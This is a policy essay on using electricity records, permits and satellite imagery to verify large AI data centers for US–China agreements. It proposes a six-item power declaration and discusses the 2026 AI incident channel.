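Chinese local governments publish investment approvals, and state bodies publish equipment tenders. In 2025 Bloomberg News used such documents to find plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips at data centers in China's western deserts. The documents contained more information about chips than about electricity, because the state grid company holds the power records of data centers that buy from the grid. Since 2023, China has also made some corporate databases harder to use from abroad.

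Chinese power plants need pollution permits, which the environment ministry lists online, so a gas or coal plant built for a data center should leave a record. But the record may not name the data center, and foreign analysts have no local reporters or court cases to supply the missing details, so they rely more heavily on satellites.

The Gulf states seem to publish even less. State-linked companies often build both the campus and the power plant, and no Gulf government appears to offer a permit database like Texas's. Most public figures come from announcements, such as the plan for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi with 1 GW reserved for OpenAI's Stargate project. Clear desert skies make the sites easier to photograph by satellite, but images can't show the terms of a gas contract.

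A Chinese analyst in Beijing can thus read a Texas air permit, while an American analyst has much less to read about Inner Mongolia. That imbalance affects what each government would gain from exchanging information.

### What power data can show about computing

Electricity sets an upper limit on computing. At 2.5 kW per chip, the figure used earlier for a large training run, a campus drawing 1 GW can run at most about 400,000 chips. The limit changes with each new generation of chips, because newer ones do more work per watt. Records of the load over time would also show how often the site went down.

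A campus's total load doesn't show what its chips are doing. A 1 GW campus could use 250 MW for a training run and the rest to answer customers' questions, and its total load would look the same if it used all its power to answer questions.

The pattern of a site's power use might in principle reveal training. Pretraining produces the rapid jumps in load described earlier, while customer demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But an outsider would need an instrument on the site's own wires, because an off-grid campus shares no wires with the public grid. Batteries smooth the jumps before they reach the generators, and operators can run other work when customer demand is low. Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognize, because most of the computers generate attempts at tasks, which is much the same work as answering customers.

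Power data also plays a modest role in research on verifying AI agreements. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Akash Wasil and three colleagues examine ten methods. Energy monitoring is among those that need little or no cooperation from the country under suspicion, while others depend on inspections or special features in the chips. On-site power weakens energy monitoring because no utility holds the meter readings, though a gigawatt of generators still needs a pipeline and gives off heat.

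Inspectors would probably need access to the hardware to tell a training run from ordinary service to users. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. An inspector could later compare the snapshots with the developer's account of its training runs. No country has adopted such a system. Power data could help inspectors choose which sites to visit and reveal large undeclared sites.

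### A minimal power declaration

The records above already cover much of what a rival needs. A short declaration of six items could fill the gaps. The example uses the ordinary 1 GW design from the previous section and assumes the local utility can supply only a quarter of the load before 2029.

| Item | Example | How an outsider could check it | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak total load | 1,000 MW | cooling equipment in satellite photographs, heat in thermal images | how many chips are in use |
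| Generating capacity | 1,300 MW | air permit, count of machines on site | mobile units stored elsewhere |
| Import limit | 250 MW | utility filings, size of the substation | a contract limit below what the wires can carry |
| Stored fuel | 48,000 MWh, or two days at full load | size of visible tanks | how full they are |
| Reason for island operation | the utility can supply only 250 MW before 2029 | the utility's letter or its published queue | any motive the owner leaves out |
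| Planned end | six months after the grid can carry the full load | progress on the power line, then removal of the turbines | whether the owner will keep the promise |

The declaration lists fuel by energy content and includes diesel, for the same reasons a fuel ceiling would. Data centers often keep diesel in tanks under each generator, where satellites can't measure it. Analysts can estimate how much crude oil a tank holds from the shadow on its floating roof, but LNG tanks have fixed roofs, so a photograph shows only their capacity.

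The owner would file the declaration with its own government every year and report large changes within, say, 30 days. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration could collect it by extending its generator survey to off-grid sites. The rule could cover every data center with a peak load above 250 MW, so that nobody would have to prove which campuses train frontier models. The agency would publish part of each declaration, and the government could give the rest to a rival that shared the same information in return.

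A declaration can be useful even though the owner could lie in it, because a lie that outsiders catch is strong evidence. In the earlier example, an analyst who saw on-site power and a month of stored fuel put the chance of a breakout project at 38%. Suppose the owner had declared only two days of fuel. If 5% of commercial owners with such tanks would misreport them by mistake, and half of breakout projects would do so deliberately, the false declaration has a likelihood ratio of 10 and would raise the analyst's estimate to about 86%. These rates are guesses, like the others in that example, but they show why the people running a breakout project might prefer to declare honestly or build less.

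An honest declaration of small fuel tanks would do less. It would mainly keep a nervous analyst from assuming that a month of fuel is stored out of sight.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to disclosing a site's import limit and fuel supply is that it could help attackers. A saboteur who knew both would know which connection to cut and for how long. The site's location and number of turbines are already public, but these two figures mostly aren't. Publishing ranges instead of exact figures would reduce this risk. A site could report its fuel supply as "under five days," "five to 14 days" or "more than 14 days," and leave the exact figure for a confidential exchange between governments.

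Confidentiality would keep the details from Iran, criminals and terrorists, but not from the government that receives them, and an American owner might fear Chinese hackers most. Declaring ranges instead of exact figures doesn't fully solve this either, because the declaration reassures China by confirming that the site can't run for long without outside supplies. An owner who considers that fact too dangerous to share can't offer this reassurance.

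India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January 1 since 1992, even through several military crises, under an agreement not to attack them. A power declaration tied to a similar promise would be easier to accept than one without it. But a state that thought a rival was close to superintelligence would find the promise hard to keep, and supporters of MAIM would not want to make it, since their strategy depends on the threat of sabotage.

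Companies would also object that peak load reveals how many chips they have. Competitors can already buy estimates from Cleanview and SemiAnalysis, so disclosure may tell them little. Publishing loads in steps of 250 MW, or a year late, would tell them even less. The government could require the exact figures immediately but keep them private.

Statements of purpose are the weakest item, because nobody can verify a motive. The form could instead ask for facts that a third party can confirm, such as the date the utility promised full power, which an analyst could check against the utility's records. Even a correct date would not prove that speed was the only reason for the plant, and some analysts might do better to ignore this line.

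Reciprocity may be the hardest political problem. The United States already publishes so much that it would reveal relatively little new information, while China would have to reveal more. Chinese officials may therefore see the proposal as an American attempt to collect intelligence. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap." A declaration would not limit any capability, but the proposal would come from the same government that restricts China's access to chips.

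### The US–China channel

On September 25, 2026, the White House announced that the US and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would share, or when the channel would open (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

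Public accounts of the agreement do not appear to mention data centers' power supplies. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the agreement to deal mainly with AI systems that cause harm. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a notification. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

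After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Coverage of Bessent's remarks mentioned data centers only in connection with export controls, because Washington had just tightened rules on overseas sites that rent computing power to Chinese customers (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

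A full exchange of power data looks unlikely soon. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future," according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The United States could still begin alone by requiring off-grid campuses to report to its energy statistics agency. This would not need China's consent and would also help grid planners.

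The incident channel might suit the narrower purpose of announcing routine tests. A campus that disconnects from the grid for a test during a crisis over Taiwan could appear to be preparing for an attack. A message the day before, giving the site and the length of the test, would take little effort to send, and satellites could confirm when the test ended if the plant returned to standby. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, partly so that neither would mistake a test for an attack.
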